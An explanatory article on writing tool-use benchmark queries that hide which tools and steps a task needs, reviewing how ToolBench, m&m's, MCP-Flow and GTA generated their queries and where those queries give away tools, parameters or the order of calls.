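# Writing tool-use test queries that do not name the tools, and checking that they require planning

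## What a query can give away

A language model only produces text, so it cannot read a calendar or look up tomorrow's weather on its own. To do such things, it can ask the program around it to run a function, called a tool. Researchers measure tool use with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test tasks with a scoring method. Each task consists of a set of tools and a query, which is a request in ordinary language. The usual aim is to learn whether a model can work out which tools the request calls for and in what order to use them. A carelessly worded query can give away the tools or their order, and then the test doesn't show whether the model could have worked them out itself.

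### What the model sees

A tool call is structured text. In the process described in *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the model writes a tool's name and arguments (the values it wants to pass), ordinary code runs the function, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model then makes another call or gives its answer. It sees the tool's definition but not its code. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a definition consists mainly of a name, a plain-language description and a schema that lists the parameters. Anthropic builds these definitions into a system prompt, the text that precedes the conversation. The model therefore receives the names and descriptions as words shortly before the query, and if the query shares some of those words, the model can pick the right tool by matching them.

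Many tools now come in groups. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers a group of them. One server might offer tools for files, and another might offer tools for a calendar or a Slack workspace. Under the standard, tool names should be unique within a server but need not be unique across servers, and it suggests that programs combining several servers prefix each tool name with a server identifier. A tool's name therefore often includes its server's name, so a query that mentions the server can give away part of the tool's name.

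If a test offered only the tools a task needs, the model would have little to choose between. Test writers therefore add distractors, which are tools the task does not need. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) offers the model an average of about 15 tools per task, of which the task needs about four. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) mixes distractors unrelated to the task with ones a model could easily confuse with the right tool, and the confusable ones account for most of the difficulty.

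A test item usually comes with a reference tool chain, a recorded sequence of calls that solves the query. *GTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) records the tool, the arguments and the returned value for every step. Such a record proves that the query has a solution. Some benchmarks also score models against it, but Bandi and colleagues do not, because a model may reach the right answer with a different sequence of calls.

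### One errand, four queries

The following example is invented. A model has six tools:

| Tool | Description | Parameters | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_calendar_events` | List calendar events for a date | date | yes |
| `geocode_address` | Convert a postal address to coordinates | address | yes |
| `get_forecast` | Return the weather forecast for coordinates and a date | latitude, longitude, date | yes |
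| `convert_currency` | Convert an amount between currencies | amount, from_currency, to_currency | no |
| `search_flights` | Search flights between two airports | origin, destination, date | no |
| `send_message` | Send a text message to a contact | contact, text | no |

The system prompt gives today's date, and the user's calendar has a dentist appointment on Thursday, with an address. The reference tool chain has three steps. `list_calendar_events` with Thursday's date returns the appointment and the address, `geocode_address` turns the address into coordinates, and `get_forecast` returns rain for those coordinates on that day. The answer is yes, take an umbrella. Here are four ways to ask:

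- (a) "Call list_calendar_events for Thursday, pass the address of my dentist appointment to geocode_address, then call get_forecast with the coordinates and tell me if I'll need an umbrella."
- (b) "Find my dentist appointment in my calendar, convert its address to coordinates and get the weather forecast there."
- (c) "Will I need an umbrella on the way to the dentist on Thursday?"
- (d) "Will I need an umbrella?"

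Query (a) only requires the model to produce calls in the right format, carry the address from one result into the next call, and read the forecast correctly. Models do make mistakes on these steps, so testing them is useful, but a model can pass (a) without working out why the calendar is relevant. With (c), the model has to infer that the umbrella question is about rain, that the relevant location is the dentist's, and that it can find that location in the calendar. It also has to deal with the calendar returning an address when the forecast tool accepts only coordinates. Query (c) doesn't hint at this mismatch, so the model can find it only by reading the parameters, which is the part of the task that most deserves to be called planning.

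Two benchmark papers criticize earlier tests for looking like (a). *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) objects to prompts that include the name of the API (the programming interface behind a tool), and *MCP-Bench* (2025) says that tasks often spell out the execution steps as well.

*ToolSense* (Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a query's wording can change a score. The researchers trained small models to name the right tool for a request from a catalogue of about 47,000. On the long, fully specified queries of an older benchmark, ToolBench, one such model had a correct tool among its first 50 guesses 95.7% of the time. On short queries, closer to what people type, the figure was 43.8%. A large part of the drop came from unfamiliar phrasing rather than missing hints, since the same model reached 87.8% on short queries after being retrained on them. A general-purpose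 text-matching method with no such training did slightly better on the short queries than on the long ones. The experiment tested only finding tools, not planning, but it shows that a high score on one style of query does not reliably predict the score on another.

### Hidden tools and hidden steps

A query is tool-implicit if it does not reveal which tools the task needs, and step-implicit if it does not reveal the steps or their order. Wang and colleagues use both terms for their own queries. Query (c) has both properties and (a) has neither, which may suggest that they always go together, but an author can remove one and leave the other:

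- "Using get_forecast, geocode_address and list_calendar_events, tell me if I'll need an umbrella on the way to the dentist on Thursday." This names every tool and is still step-implicit. The order of the names is the reverse of the order of use, and the model has to work out for itself that the calendar comes first.
- "Look up where I have to be for the dentist on Thursday, then pin down the spot, then see if it'll be wet there." This lays out the steps in order without naming a tool.

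The second query is a less clean example than the first. With only six tools in the set, almost any description of a step identifies its tool, so "pin down the spot" points to `geocode_address`. If the set had four tools for looking up places and five for weather, the same sentence would still give the steps but leave a real choice of tools. The two properties are independent by definition, but how far an author can separate them in practice depends on the distractors.

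Both also come in degrees, because a query can reveal one call and hide another. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2026) classifies single calls as explicit or implicit. In its example, a user who wants a cinema ticket either asks the model to check the showtimes and then book the first one, or just asks for a ticket to the film. The booking is explicit in both requests. The showtime lookup is implicit in the second, but the model cannot book without it.

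Their work concerns training data, but the method also applies to tests. They generate the chain of calls first, pick some calls to hide, and have a model write a request that mentions only the rest. They choose the hidden calls at random, except that some other call must use each hidden call's output, and a hidden call may rely only on calls that are already hidden. They could hide the showtime lookup but not the booking, since the booking is what the user wants. The umbrella appears in (c) because the final call has to stay visible. "Umbrella" suggests the weather, and with only one weather tool in the set, it nearly gives away `get_forecast`. This isn't a flaw in the query, because a solvable query has to state its goal, and the goal will always give some clue to the last tool. If the clue makes the choice too easy, it is better to add a closer distractor, such as a tool that returns only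 the current weather, than to make the goal less clear.

### Kinds of leak

A leak is wording that gives away a tool, parameter or step the model was meant to work out. (People also use the word for test items that turn up in training data, which is a different problem.) Some leaks are easier for an author to spot than others.

Exact names, including server names, are easy to detect because a program can find them by comparing strings. Query (a) contains three. Hathidara and colleagues reject any query that includes the name of a correct tool verbatim. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a simulated user's message to the model fails the check if it contains function names or tool-call syntax.

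Brands and data sources are harder to screen out, because their names can also be ordinary words. "What's on my Google Calendar on Thursday?" names no function, but it identifies the server to use if the set includes one Google server. *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index* (2026) reports this difficulty when hiding the tool names in StableToolBench, another tool-use benchmark. The procedure masked names that are ordinary words or numbers only where the text clearly used them as names, so a brand without quotation marks could remain. In an example prompt from Bandi and colleagues, the user refers only to "our own online database", and the model has to discover that the data are in Notion, a workspace and database service.

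A query can also give away a tool by copying wording from its description, as (b) does. It contains no tool name and would pass a string check, but "convert its address to coordinates" is the description of `geocode_address` with one word changed and another left out, and "weather forecast" is copied from the description of `get_forecast`. Authors who write with the tool list open easily make this mistake, and so do models that write queries from the same list.

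Parameter names give away less, but sometimes they reveal the part the model should have to work out. "What's the forecast for the latitude and longitude of my dentist on Thursday?" sounds unnatural, and it reveals that the forecast tool requires coordinates, which was the only difficulty in the task. The query must still include parameter values such as "Thursday" and "my dentist", because only the user knows them.

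The last kind of giveaway is the order of the steps, which a query can reveal even without words like "first" or "then". The three clauses of (b) are in the same order as the three calls in the chain, so a model can take them one at a time without having to plan. Crouse and colleagues discard requests in which the details appear in the same order as the calls.

### Implicit or underspecified

Queries (c) and (d) are both short, but only (d) is underspecified, meaning that it lacks a fact that the task needs and the tools cannot supply. Query (c) leaves out the tools and the steps but includes every fact that the model cannot look up. Query (d) also leaves out the day and the outing. The calendar may hold four appointments this week, and the model cannot use any of the six tools to find out which one the user means or where the user is.

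The test for each missing fact is whether the model can obtain it. Query (c) omits the dentist's address, but the address is in the calendar. Query (b) gives away all three tools but omits the day, which a model can find by checking the calendar day by day. Whether a query is underspecified depends on the available tools and the system prompt as much as on its wording. With an extra tool that returns the user's location, (d) becomes a reasonable question about where the user is now. Without today's date in the system prompt, (c) becomes underspecified, because the model has no tool for finding which date "Thursday" is.

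*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests which details a task can omit. The researchers deleted pieces of information from tasks that models could already solve, ran agents on each shortened task several times, and sorted the tasks by outcome. A missing piece was critical if the agents always failed without it. If they always succeeded, the gap was "benign", meaning that they could infer what was missing. On tasks from MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100% to 60.5% without one piece of information and to 38.7% without two, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. It regained 13 and 42 points respectively when it could ask a simulated user questions. Part of the drop is due to selection, since the researchers chose half of the shortened tasks because agents always failed them. The recovery is more informative because it shows that the model could do the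 work once it had the missing information.

Papers use these terms differently. Pu and colleagues count an unclear data source or tool as a form of underspecification, and their example is a customer table in an unnamed database. If only one available database has such a table, the model can find it and the query is merely implicit, but if two do, the model has to ask. *MCP-Bench* calls instructions "underspecified" or "fuzzy" when they leave the agent to infer the tools, which is closer to (c) than to (d).

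Models also confuse the two. In 24 of the 62 GPT-4 errors that Wang and colleagues classified, the model asked the user for more information even though the query and its images contained enough to solve the task. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of the opposite mistake. A user asks to add a company's stock to a watchlist without saying which company, and one model guesses Apple and adds it. The user later names a different company, but Apple stays on the list.

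*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes three reactions to an underspecified query: the model asks for the missing details, states an assumption and goes ahead, or shows no sign of noticing that anything is missing. A good model given (d) asks "Where are you going, and when?", but a test that expects the three-call chain will mark that as a failure. In the watchlist case, the reference for the first turn is an empty chain, so the model that made no calls and asked for the company's name was correct.

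## ToolBench, m&amp;m's and MCP-Flow: generating queries from a list of tools

Thousands of queries are too many to write by hand, so authors usually pick a few tools, show their descriptions to a language model, and ask it to write a request that would use them. This reverses ordinary use, in which a user starts with a problem and the model looks for tools that fit it.

In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) built ToolBench from 16,464 functions on RapidAPI, an online marketplace for APIs. RapidAPI's functions come in groups. A group about cats, for example, has one function that returns all its cat facts and another that returns a random one. For each batch of queries, a program sampled a few functions. ChatGPT received their documentation, three worked examples by human experts and a list of requirements, and returned ten queries, each with the functions it would need. A filter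 dropped any query that relied on a function outside the sample. Functions drawn at random from the whole marketplace are rarely related, so for queries that span several groups, the program drew two to five groups from the same category or collection. This process produced nearly 200,000 queries.

For *m&m's*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) drew a graph of 33 tools, with an arrow from one tool to another wherever the first tool's output is a valid input for the second. They sampled a path through the graph, attached a real input such as a photograph, and then asked GPT-4 for two queries. Because the path already gave the order of the tools, an ordinary program could write out the reference tool chain.

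The great advantage of this method is that the answer exists before the query, so nobody has to solve the query to label it. Starting from the answer also explains what tends to go wrong. The generating model has to write a request that needs every tool on its list, and the safest way is to ask for each tool's output in turn. Its information about the tools comes mainly from their descriptions, so it reuses their wording. If the list is in calling order, the model can also use it as an outline. The typical result is a query like (b) in the umbrella example.

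### What the prompts asked for

Qin and colleagues only mildly discouraged ChatGPT from naming the functions, telling it near the end of the requirements to "try to avoid explicitly specifying which API to employ in the query". Most of the other requirements worked against this. Every query had to use two to five functions, be at least thirty words long and contain the parameter values, with made-up street names and companies where necessary. The last three of every ten queries had to be long and use all the functions provided. Asking for values is reasonable, but the other requirements encourage queries that work through the list of functions.

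The sample queries in the instructions set a worse example. In one, for a group of climate functions, the user asks first for today's weather, then for the frequency of September rain in Ohio, and finally for climate news. Each function gets its own clause, and the clauses are joined by sequence words, although none of the functions uses the result of another. In a second sample, the user wants to name a kitten after Kobe Bryant and writes "Get me some cat facts and NBA news". The two function groups are called `cat-facts` and `nba_news`. A program that looks for exact names would miss both, because the query has spaces where the names have a hyphen and an underscore.

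Ma and colleagues were stricter about hiding tool names but revealed more of the order of the steps. In their published prompt, they asked GPT-4 for tasks that need "a combined workflow of image classification, followed by wikipedia simple search", and said that the queries should sound natural and not mention either tool. They did not tell GPT-4 to hide the steps. Three annotators then judged whether each plan solved its query perfectly. This check catches wrong plans, but not queries that give the plan away. It may even favour such queries, since annotators can agree more easily that a plan fits a query when the query states the plan.

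### Marking the phrases

Wang and colleagues, the GTA team, reprint a query from each of these benchmarks to show what they wanted to avoid. The ToolBench query asks for ASCII art, which is pictures made of text characters. The m&m's query asks for a picture for a children's book. Marked phrase by phrase, they look like this:

| Benchmark | Phrase in the query | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
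| ToolBench | "ASCII art representation" (twice) | the group, whose name is ASCII Art |
| ToolBench | "of a mathematical equation" | `matheq`, whose name abbreviates the phrase |
| ToolBench | "of the text" | `figlet`, which draws words in large letters |
| ToolBench | (none) | `list figlet styles` |
| m&m's | "I need an illustration" | image generation |
| m&m's | "After we have the image" | that the image comes first |
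| m&m's | "identify all the objects" | object detection |
| m&m's | "then add labels to them" | tagging, and its place after detection |

Wang and colleagues say that both queries state their steps and tool types explicitly. This is nearly right for the ToolBench query, but no phrase in it points to `list figlet styles`. Perhaps a careful model should look up the styles before drawing, and the query hides that step. But the user asks for no particular style, so the call may be unnecessary. Either way, the query requires little planning, because neither drawing depends on the other.

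This query is a worked example from the ToolBench prompt. Qin and colleagues attribute those examples to human experts, though Wang and colleagues present this one as AI-generated. Another example is more explicit, naming `figlet` and giving the order of the steps against the prompt's own advice: "You can first retrieve available figlet styles and then generate ASCII art". ChatGPT was imitating human-written examples, so an author who uses this method should check the examples for leaks before attributing them to the generator.

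The m&m's query is more instructive because it avoids naming the tools, as required, and still gives the whole plan. It uses "illustration" for image generation, "identify" for detect and "labels" for tags. Almost the only choice left is between object detection and image segmentation, since both return objects that the tagging tool accepts. An author could ask instead for "a page for my children's book with a big group of kids in a park and the name of everything next to it". This invented version hides the tools and the steps, but it also allows a shortcut that the explicit steps ruled out. A good image generator might draw the words itself, and then the three-step chain is no longer the only solution.

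A single-step query avoids most of this. In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark APIBench by having GPT-4 write ten queries for each of 1,645 machine-learning functions. They told it to avoid "any API names or hints", a broader ban than ToolBench's. In the query that Wang and colleagues reprint, a company wants to help a zoo "detect movement of different animals" with a model from TensorFlowHub. "Detect" points to object detection, and TensorFlowHub is one of the three collections in the benchmark, so naming it narrows the search much as naming an MCP server would. But because the answer is a single call, the query can't reveal the order of calls or test planning.

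Working from tools to problems also produces requests that nobody would make. In *Quality Matters*, Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) quote a ToolBench-style request from a "language enthusiast" who wants to explore translations between Russian, Japanese and Arabic and would also like a list of language codes. The request for codes seems to have been added only so that a function would be used. Using ChatGPT to check ToolBench's training queries, they found that 22.1% contained incoherent requests, 18.2% contained requests that the tools could not fulfil, and 20.4% lacked necessary details. In all, they flagged 47.3% for at least one of these flaws. The checks flagged somewhat too many queries. On 50 queries that people also examined, 72% of the flagged ones were really flawed, and the checks caught 90% of the flawed ones. If those rates hold for the whole set, the true share is about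 38%, which is still high for data that many later projects reused.

### MCP-Flow's stricter prompt

*MCP-Flow* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from GTA's) applied the method to 11,536 tools on 1,166 MCP servers. GPT-4o received one tool's name, description and parameters, plus its server's name and description, and had to write five candidate queries. Under the prompt's rules, a query could not name the server or the tool and "must not look similar to the tool description". Neither ToolBench nor m&m's had a rule like the second one, which addresses wording that a query can borrow from the description even when names are banned.

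The queries then went through two rounds of rewriting. In the first, a model compared each query with the tool's parameters and filled in any missing values. This keeps queries from being underspecified, but it can also remove a step that the model answering the query would have had to work out. One sample query is "What's the current temperature at 40.7128,-74.0060?" Those are the coordinates of New York, and most people would just name the city. A model answering it would then have to find the coordinates first, as in the umbrella example, whereas the query as written needs only one call. Other samples do use place names, such as a question about the weather in Gweru, Zimbabwe. The second round made the queries harder, for instance by adding detail or a need for reasoning, and allowed only 10 to 20 extra words each time.

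Three filters then removed unsuitable queries:

- **Similarity to the description.** A program converted the query and the tool description into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and discarded the query if their similarity exceeded 0.8. Wang, Niu and colleagues chose the threshold by trial, on the grounds that closer queries make tool selection trivial.
- **Choice of tool.** GPT-4o and another model, DeepSeek-V3, each tried to pick the right tool from a set of three, the other two drawn at random. A query went out only if both failed.
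- **Quality.** DeepSeek-V3 scored each query for clarity, specificity, relevance and completeness, and anything below 6 out of 10 went out.

The tool-choice filter is the only one with a reported outcome, and it removed a "negligible" number of queries. Wang, Niu and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the labels are reliable, but the result would be the same if the queries made the choice of tool obvious. The filter favors queries that reveal their tool, because they always pass and subtler ones might not. The quality score has a similar bias, since it rewards specificity and has no criterion for leaks. Only the similarity filter counts against queries that reveal their tool.

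Human review supports the labels. Annotators checked 300 queries and agreed in at least 96% of cases that the labelled tool was the best of ten candidates. They found a tool unnecessary in no more than 2.5%. The evidence on wording is harder to interpret, because the paper defines "complexity" as the similarity between queries and tool descriptions but treats a higher value as better. MCP-Flow scores 0.56 and an older dataset, ToolACE, scores 0.44. If the score really is similarity, MCP-Flow's queries are closer to their tool descriptions than ToolACE's, which is the opposite of what the ban was meant to achieve.

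### Whether a ban is enough

The best evidence on what clues to the tools remain when queries can't name them comes from ToolBench. In *STUN-Bench*, Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta (2026) studied 729 test queries that StableToolBench took from ToolBench. They trained a simple classifier, which weighs individual words and ignores sentence structure, on 25,000 other ToolBench queries labelled with their tools. It picked a correct tool for 81.7% of the test queries, 23 points more than the best system that used a language model to choose. It still did so for 77.4% after they removed more of the training queries that closely resembled test queries. They attribute the classifier's success to the queries having been generated from the tool descriptions and sharing their vocabulary.

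The classifier had seen other queries about the same tools, though, so its score mainly shows that queries written around one tool resemble each other. A more direct test used BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. It searched only the tool descriptions in a catalogue of 3,180 entries and put a correct one in its top five results for 68.9% of 309 queries. Three general-purpose neural search models, which compare meanings instead of words, scored 68.9%, 76.4% and 79.0%, so counting shared words did nearly as well.

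On a second pool, which contained no ToolBench material, BM25 scored only 13.6%. Wording can explain only part of the gap, because the three neural models also fell, to between 11.7% and 18.1%, so the second pool must be harder for other reasons too. Still, wording does seem to contribute. The pool comes from ToolRet, a collection of tool-search tasks. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (2025), the paper on ToolRet, reports low word overlap between the collection's queries and the tools they need, so heavy overlap is not a feature of every tool benchmark.

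Neither study tested MCP-Flow, whose ban is stricter than ToolBench's, so the closest evidence is in MCP-Flow's own results. On servers held out from training, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, chose the right tool from ten candidates 59.2% of the time before training on MCP-Flow queries and 98.4% afterwards. Training may have taught it several things, including to call a tool at all, but such a high score from so small a model suggests that matching the request to a description was usually enough. With 100 candidates, it averaged 64.7% over all the test sets, so the ten-candidate task was easy partly because it had few distractors.

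A ban also affects only the wording of a query, and the need behind it still comes from the tool. Given a tool for weather alerts, a model writes "Show current weather alerts for TX", another of MCP-Flow's samples. It is unlikely to write "Should we move Saturday's wedding indoors?", which might call for a forecast, an alert and the address of the venue. MCP-Flow's queries are also mostly built around one call each, so its ban doesn't address how to hide the order of several calls. Wang, Niu and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their tasks and the behaviour of real users, and consider it largely unavoidable in generated data. To try to narrow this gap, MCP-Bench has a model rewrite the finished task, and GTA has people write new queries based on a set of example queries.

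### Scale and cost

Generating queries from a list of tools covers more tools than any other method. GTA has 229 tasks and 14 tools, while MCP-Flow has 68,733 queries with their calls. New servers also appear faster than people could write queries for them. For MCP-Flow, collecting the configuration of each additional server took 42 seconds on average and cost about 25 cents in GPT-4o usage. ToolBench and MCP-Flow were also built largely for training, where a query that gives away the tool does less harm because a model can still learn from it to produce a correct call.

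Adding queries makes a test score more precise, but it doesn't remove the bias from leaks, which push scores in one direction. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way with 229 tasks, and about 1.4 points with 5,216 queries, the size of one of MCP-Flow's test sets. Checking the generated queries by hand also takes back much of the labor saved by generating them. Of the 4,427 queries that GPT-4 wrote for m&m's, all three annotators approved 1,565. Ma and colleagues then removed queries with poor results and thinned out those using the most common tools, which left 882. None of these checks was for leaks.

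## GTA: people expand a set of model examples

People wrote GTA's queries. Wang and colleagues built the benchmark in 2023 and 2024 with researchers and student annotators, who earned about $40 a day. Every query comes with one or two images, such as a photo of a restaurant table or a screenshot of a map. Most of the 14 tools work on those images by reading text, describing the picture, finding an object, drawing a box, adding text or changing the style. A few others calculate, plot or search the web.

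The team first wrote 15 model examples, called exemplars. Annotators then wrote new queries by varying the exemplars according to fixed rules, a method known as exemplar expansion. Like the generators behind ToolBench and m&m's, the annotators started from a set of tools and had to think of a request that needed them. But they knew from their own lives when people add up a bill or follow a recipe, and the images let them write "this dish" or "this animal" and leave the model to find out what it is. Most of the models tested in 2024, such as Llama 3, could read only text, so they had to call a tool to learn what an image showed. A benchmark without images can get much the same effect by keeping a fact in a record that only a tool can read, as with the dentist's address in the umbrella query.

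### Three principles, six parts and one rule about tools

Under the three principles for a query, the tools must be able to solve it, it must not state the steps, and it must be meaningful and come from a real-world situation. Wang and colleagues found it hard to satisfy all three at once, because the image, the request and the tools have to fit together.

Each sample has six parts. Here they are with the contents of one exemplar, about vitamin C:

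| Part | Requirement | Vitamin C exemplar |
|---|---|---|
| Image files | from the web, with the address recorded, or made by the annotator | a photo of an orange |
| Query | in English, with no obvious reference to a tool | how many grams of this fruit give a 23-year-old woman her recommended vitamin C? |
| Tools | those needed for the solution | ImageDescription, GoogleSearch, Calculator |
| Steps | two or more | identify the fruit, look up its vitamin C, look up the recommended intake, calculate |
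| Answer | a single definite one, unless the task is to generate text or an image | 142 |
| Evidence | for searches, the address and a screenshot of the page with the answer | pages from Wikipedia and the US National Institutes of Health |

Oranges have 53 mg of vitamin C per 100 g and the recommended intake for women is 75 mg, so the answer is 75 ÷ 53 × 100, or about 142 g. The steps and evidence were working notes for the annotators, and the finished dataset has a recorded tool chain instead.

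A query "needs to avoid obvious references to a tool". The annotators' instructions give "Please detect the orange" as a counterexample because it clearly refers to the tool DetectGivenObject. The paper's main text gives another, "please describe the image for me", which points to ImageDescription. Both counterexamples repeat a word from the tool's name, or nearly so, and a single call would satisfy either request. The instructions don't define "obvious", and the counterexamples don't help an annotator decide about subtler hints, such as a synonym for the tool's action or the name of a parameter.

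### Ten new queries from each exemplar

Annotators had to write ten new queries for every exemplar:

- Six keep the exemplar's tools and put them in new scenarios, all different from one another.
- Two replace one of the tools.
- Two change the number of tools. An exemplar with two tools gains one tool in the first new query and two in the second. One with three tools loses a tool in one query and gains a tool in the other. One with four tools loses one, then two.

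Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the vitamin C exemplar. They keep its three tools but change the scenario, using a photo of a dairy cow. The user asks for the most milk "this animal" can produce in 725 days, according to the website Midwest Dairy. The site gives six to seven gallons a day, so the answer is 7 × 725, or 5,075 gallons. The tool chain is slightly shorter than in the exemplar about the orange, because it needs one search instead of two.

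They expand one example by replacing GoogleSearch with CountGivenObject. In the new query, the user gives the prices of an apple, a pear and a banana and asks, "How many dollars do these fruits cost?" The photo shows only apples. Apples are 80 cents each and the answer is $7.20, so there are nine. The query contains every number except the count, but the model can't tell which price applies until it identifies the fruit in the photo.

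The last expansion adds CountGivenObject to the original three tools. Its image shows bottles of cola. The question is how much sugar they contain if each holds 500 g of drink, and the answer is 135 g.

The cola query also inherits a flaw from the exemplar, since both tell the model to search. The exemplar says that the model "can look for information in" two named sources, and the cola query has nearly the same sentence with the US Department of Agriculture as the source. Naming a source has a purpose, because GTA requires that search questions really need a search, but the cow query names one with just "According to", without telling the model to search.

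Wang and colleagues did not apply their rules strictly. They wrote sample expansions for 12 of the 15 exemplars to illustrate the same-tools rule, and at least two of these change the tools. For example, the exemplar "What is x in the equation?" uses Solver and MathOCR, which reads formulas. Its expansion is a request to graph a formula and uses Plot instead of Solver.

### Filtering, and solving every query by hand

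After the expansion, Wang and colleagues checked the queries by hand and removed those that broke the expansion requirements. They don't report how many they removed or why, so it is hard to know how often annotators missed a tool reference or how strictly the reviewers interpreted "obvious".

Three annotators with a computer science background then solved the remaining queries with the real tools. They followed the written steps, called each tool from a short Python program, and recorded the arguments and the returned value. If a tool failed on an image, for instance by misreading the text in a diagram, they discarded the query. Running the tools is a much stronger check than reading a plan and judging whether it looks right, as the m&m's annotators did.

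For each query, however, the annotators received a tool chain written by GPT-4 as an example of the format. They had their own steps to follow and were told to use the example only for the format, but a ready-made chain is tempting to accept when it works. GPT-4 was also one of the models tested, and part of the scoring compares a model's calls with the annotators' chains, so chains copied from GPT-4 could favor it. Example chains generated by a program from the annotators' steps would have shown the format equally well without this risk.

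### 165 queries by the rules, 229 in the benchmark

Fifteen exemplars with ten expansions each make 165 queries, but GTA has 229. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Counting the researchers' sample expansions separately adds at most 14, which leaves at least 50 unexplained. The filter and the discarded queries should also have made the total smaller. Perhaps several annotators expanded the same exemplar. The instructions for recording tool chains mention "about 200 queries", so the extra ones probably existed by then.

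The number of tools per query doesn't follow from the rules either. Ten of the exemplars use two tools, three use three and two use four. Applying the rules exactly would give the middle column of this table:

| Tools in the query | Expected from the rules | In GTA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 17 |
| 2 | 95 | 147 |
| 3 | 39 | 50 |
| 4 | 31 | 15 |
| Total | 165 | 229 |

Every exemplar has at least two tools, and no rule reduces a set to one, so the 17 single-tool queries must have come from somewhere else. The paper shows a query about how many boxes of eggs a recipe needs twice, once with four tools and once with three, without Calculator. This suggests that annotators may have dropped tools that turned out to be unnecessary, which would have turned some two-tool queries into single-tool ones. Single-tool queries test little planning, like APIBench's single-call queries.

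The shortage of four-tool queries matters more for a test of planning. They make up less than 7% of GTA, although the rules for annotators would give 19%. Discarding queries on which a tool failed removes long chains more often than short ones, but this probably explains only part of the gap. If each tool works on 90% of the images, 81% of two-tool queries and 66% of four-tool queries survive, which would lower the four-tool share only to about 16%. Annotators probably also wrote fewer four-tool queries than the rules required, or recorded them with fewer tools.

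### The exemplars against GTA's own rule

On the project page, Wang and colleagues describe all of GTA's questions as tool-implicit and step-implicit. The model examples are useful for testing this claim because the annotators copied them.

The first exemplar does very well at leaving the planning to the model. A user asks "How much should I pay for the beer on the table", going by the price on the menu. The listed tools are ImageDescription, CountGivenObject, OCR (which reads text in an image) and Calculator, but the query has no word for counting, reading or multiplying. The model has to work out that the bill depends on the number of bottles and the brand, that the brand is on the label, and that the price is on the menu. The query doesn't give the order of the steps either. The word "menu" suggests that there is something to read, but a real customer would use it too.

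Other exemplars expose one or two of their tools:

| Phrase in the exemplar | Tool it points to | Tools that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| "Please circle it in the screenshot" | DrawBox | OCR |
| "generate a picture of cake" | TextToImage | ImageDescription |
| "into a statistical chart" | Plot | OCR, ImageDescription |
| "Convert the photo to cartoon style" and "using font size 16" | ImageStylization and AddText | ImageDescription, DetectGivenObject |

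The exposed tools produce the picture that the user wants, and the hidden ones gather information for it. Some of this exposure is unavoidable, just as the umbrella query has to include the word "umbrella", and "circle" isn't even DrawBox's own word. But only one of the 14 tools draws marks, so the model has no choice of drawing tool. It does have a choice when reading images, because the set includes both OCR and MathOCR, and both ImageDescription and a tool that describes one region. Adding a second drawing tool would improve the screenshot query more than any rewording.

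The cartoon query is harder to defend. "Font size" names one of AddText's inputs, and "style" strongly hints at ImageStylization. An author could instead write, "Make this look like a page from a comic, with a title over his head." That version needs the same tools and hides them better, but it would cause a problem for the scoring. GTA scores the tool calls rather than the pictures a model produces. For each image tool in the reference chain, the scoring program checks whether the model used the tool and how similar its arguments are to the recorded ones, then multiplies the results. One missing tool makes the score zero, and an argument that the query doesn't specify would lower the score unfairly. The query therefore has to give the font size for the comparison to work. An author who wants to hide such details needs another way to score the result, such as having a person or a model look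 at the picture.

Flaws in an exemplar also spread to the queries modeled on it. The sample expansion of the cartoon query asks for a short poem about a landscape, "an ink drawing" of the picture, and the poem placed in the upper right corner in font size 10. It reveals the same two tools and parameter as the exemplar. It also lists DetectGivenObject among its tools, although none of its steps detects an object and placing text in a corner doesn't require detection. The tool seems to be there only because the exemplar had it.

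The scores are partly consistent with this. For each category of tool, Wang and colleagues report an F1 score, which is high when a model selects the right tools and few wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 89.55 on the two creativity tools, TextToImage and ImageStylization, and 67.61 on the perception tools, which the exemplars tend to leave implicit. The gap was larger for GPT-3.5, which scored 97.3 and 58.99. But creativity was the best category for only nine of the 16 models, and Claude 3 Opus was not one of them, so the wording can't be the only cause. The creativity tools may also be easier to select because few other tools in the set do similar things.

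### What fixed tool sets do to variety

The expansion rules vary the subject matter of the queries, for example by replacing beer with eggs or an orange with a cow, but they vary the structure of the tasks much less. The 15 exemplars use only 13 different tool sets, because three of them use OCR and Calculator. If annotators follow the rules, 105 of every 165 queries use one of those 13 sets. A model that reliably reads an image and then does some arithmetic will solve questions about a shopping bill, a bottle of fish oil and a choice of lunch dishes in much the same way.

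The reference chains are also short, with 557 calls in total, or about 2.4 per query. Using every listed tool exactly once would take 521 calls, so only about 36 calls in the whole benchmark repeat a tool. *ReGRPO* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, describes the tasks as requiring "short reasoning chains". When a query needs two tools, choosing them often determines their order. For example, DrawBox needs a location, which the model gets from OCR, so OCR has to run first. For most of GTA's queries, choosing the tools is therefore the larger part of the planning.

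Similar queries also make the score less precise, because queries from the same exemplar are likely to succeed or fail together. Answer accuracy covers the 172 queries with text answers. If those queries were independent, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way. With 15 queries per exemplar and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4, and the margin grows to about 11.5 points. The correlation is a guess, since Wang and colleagues don't report results by exemplar. An author who uses this method should record which exemplar each query came from, which takes almost no effort and makes it possible to calculate the actual correlation.

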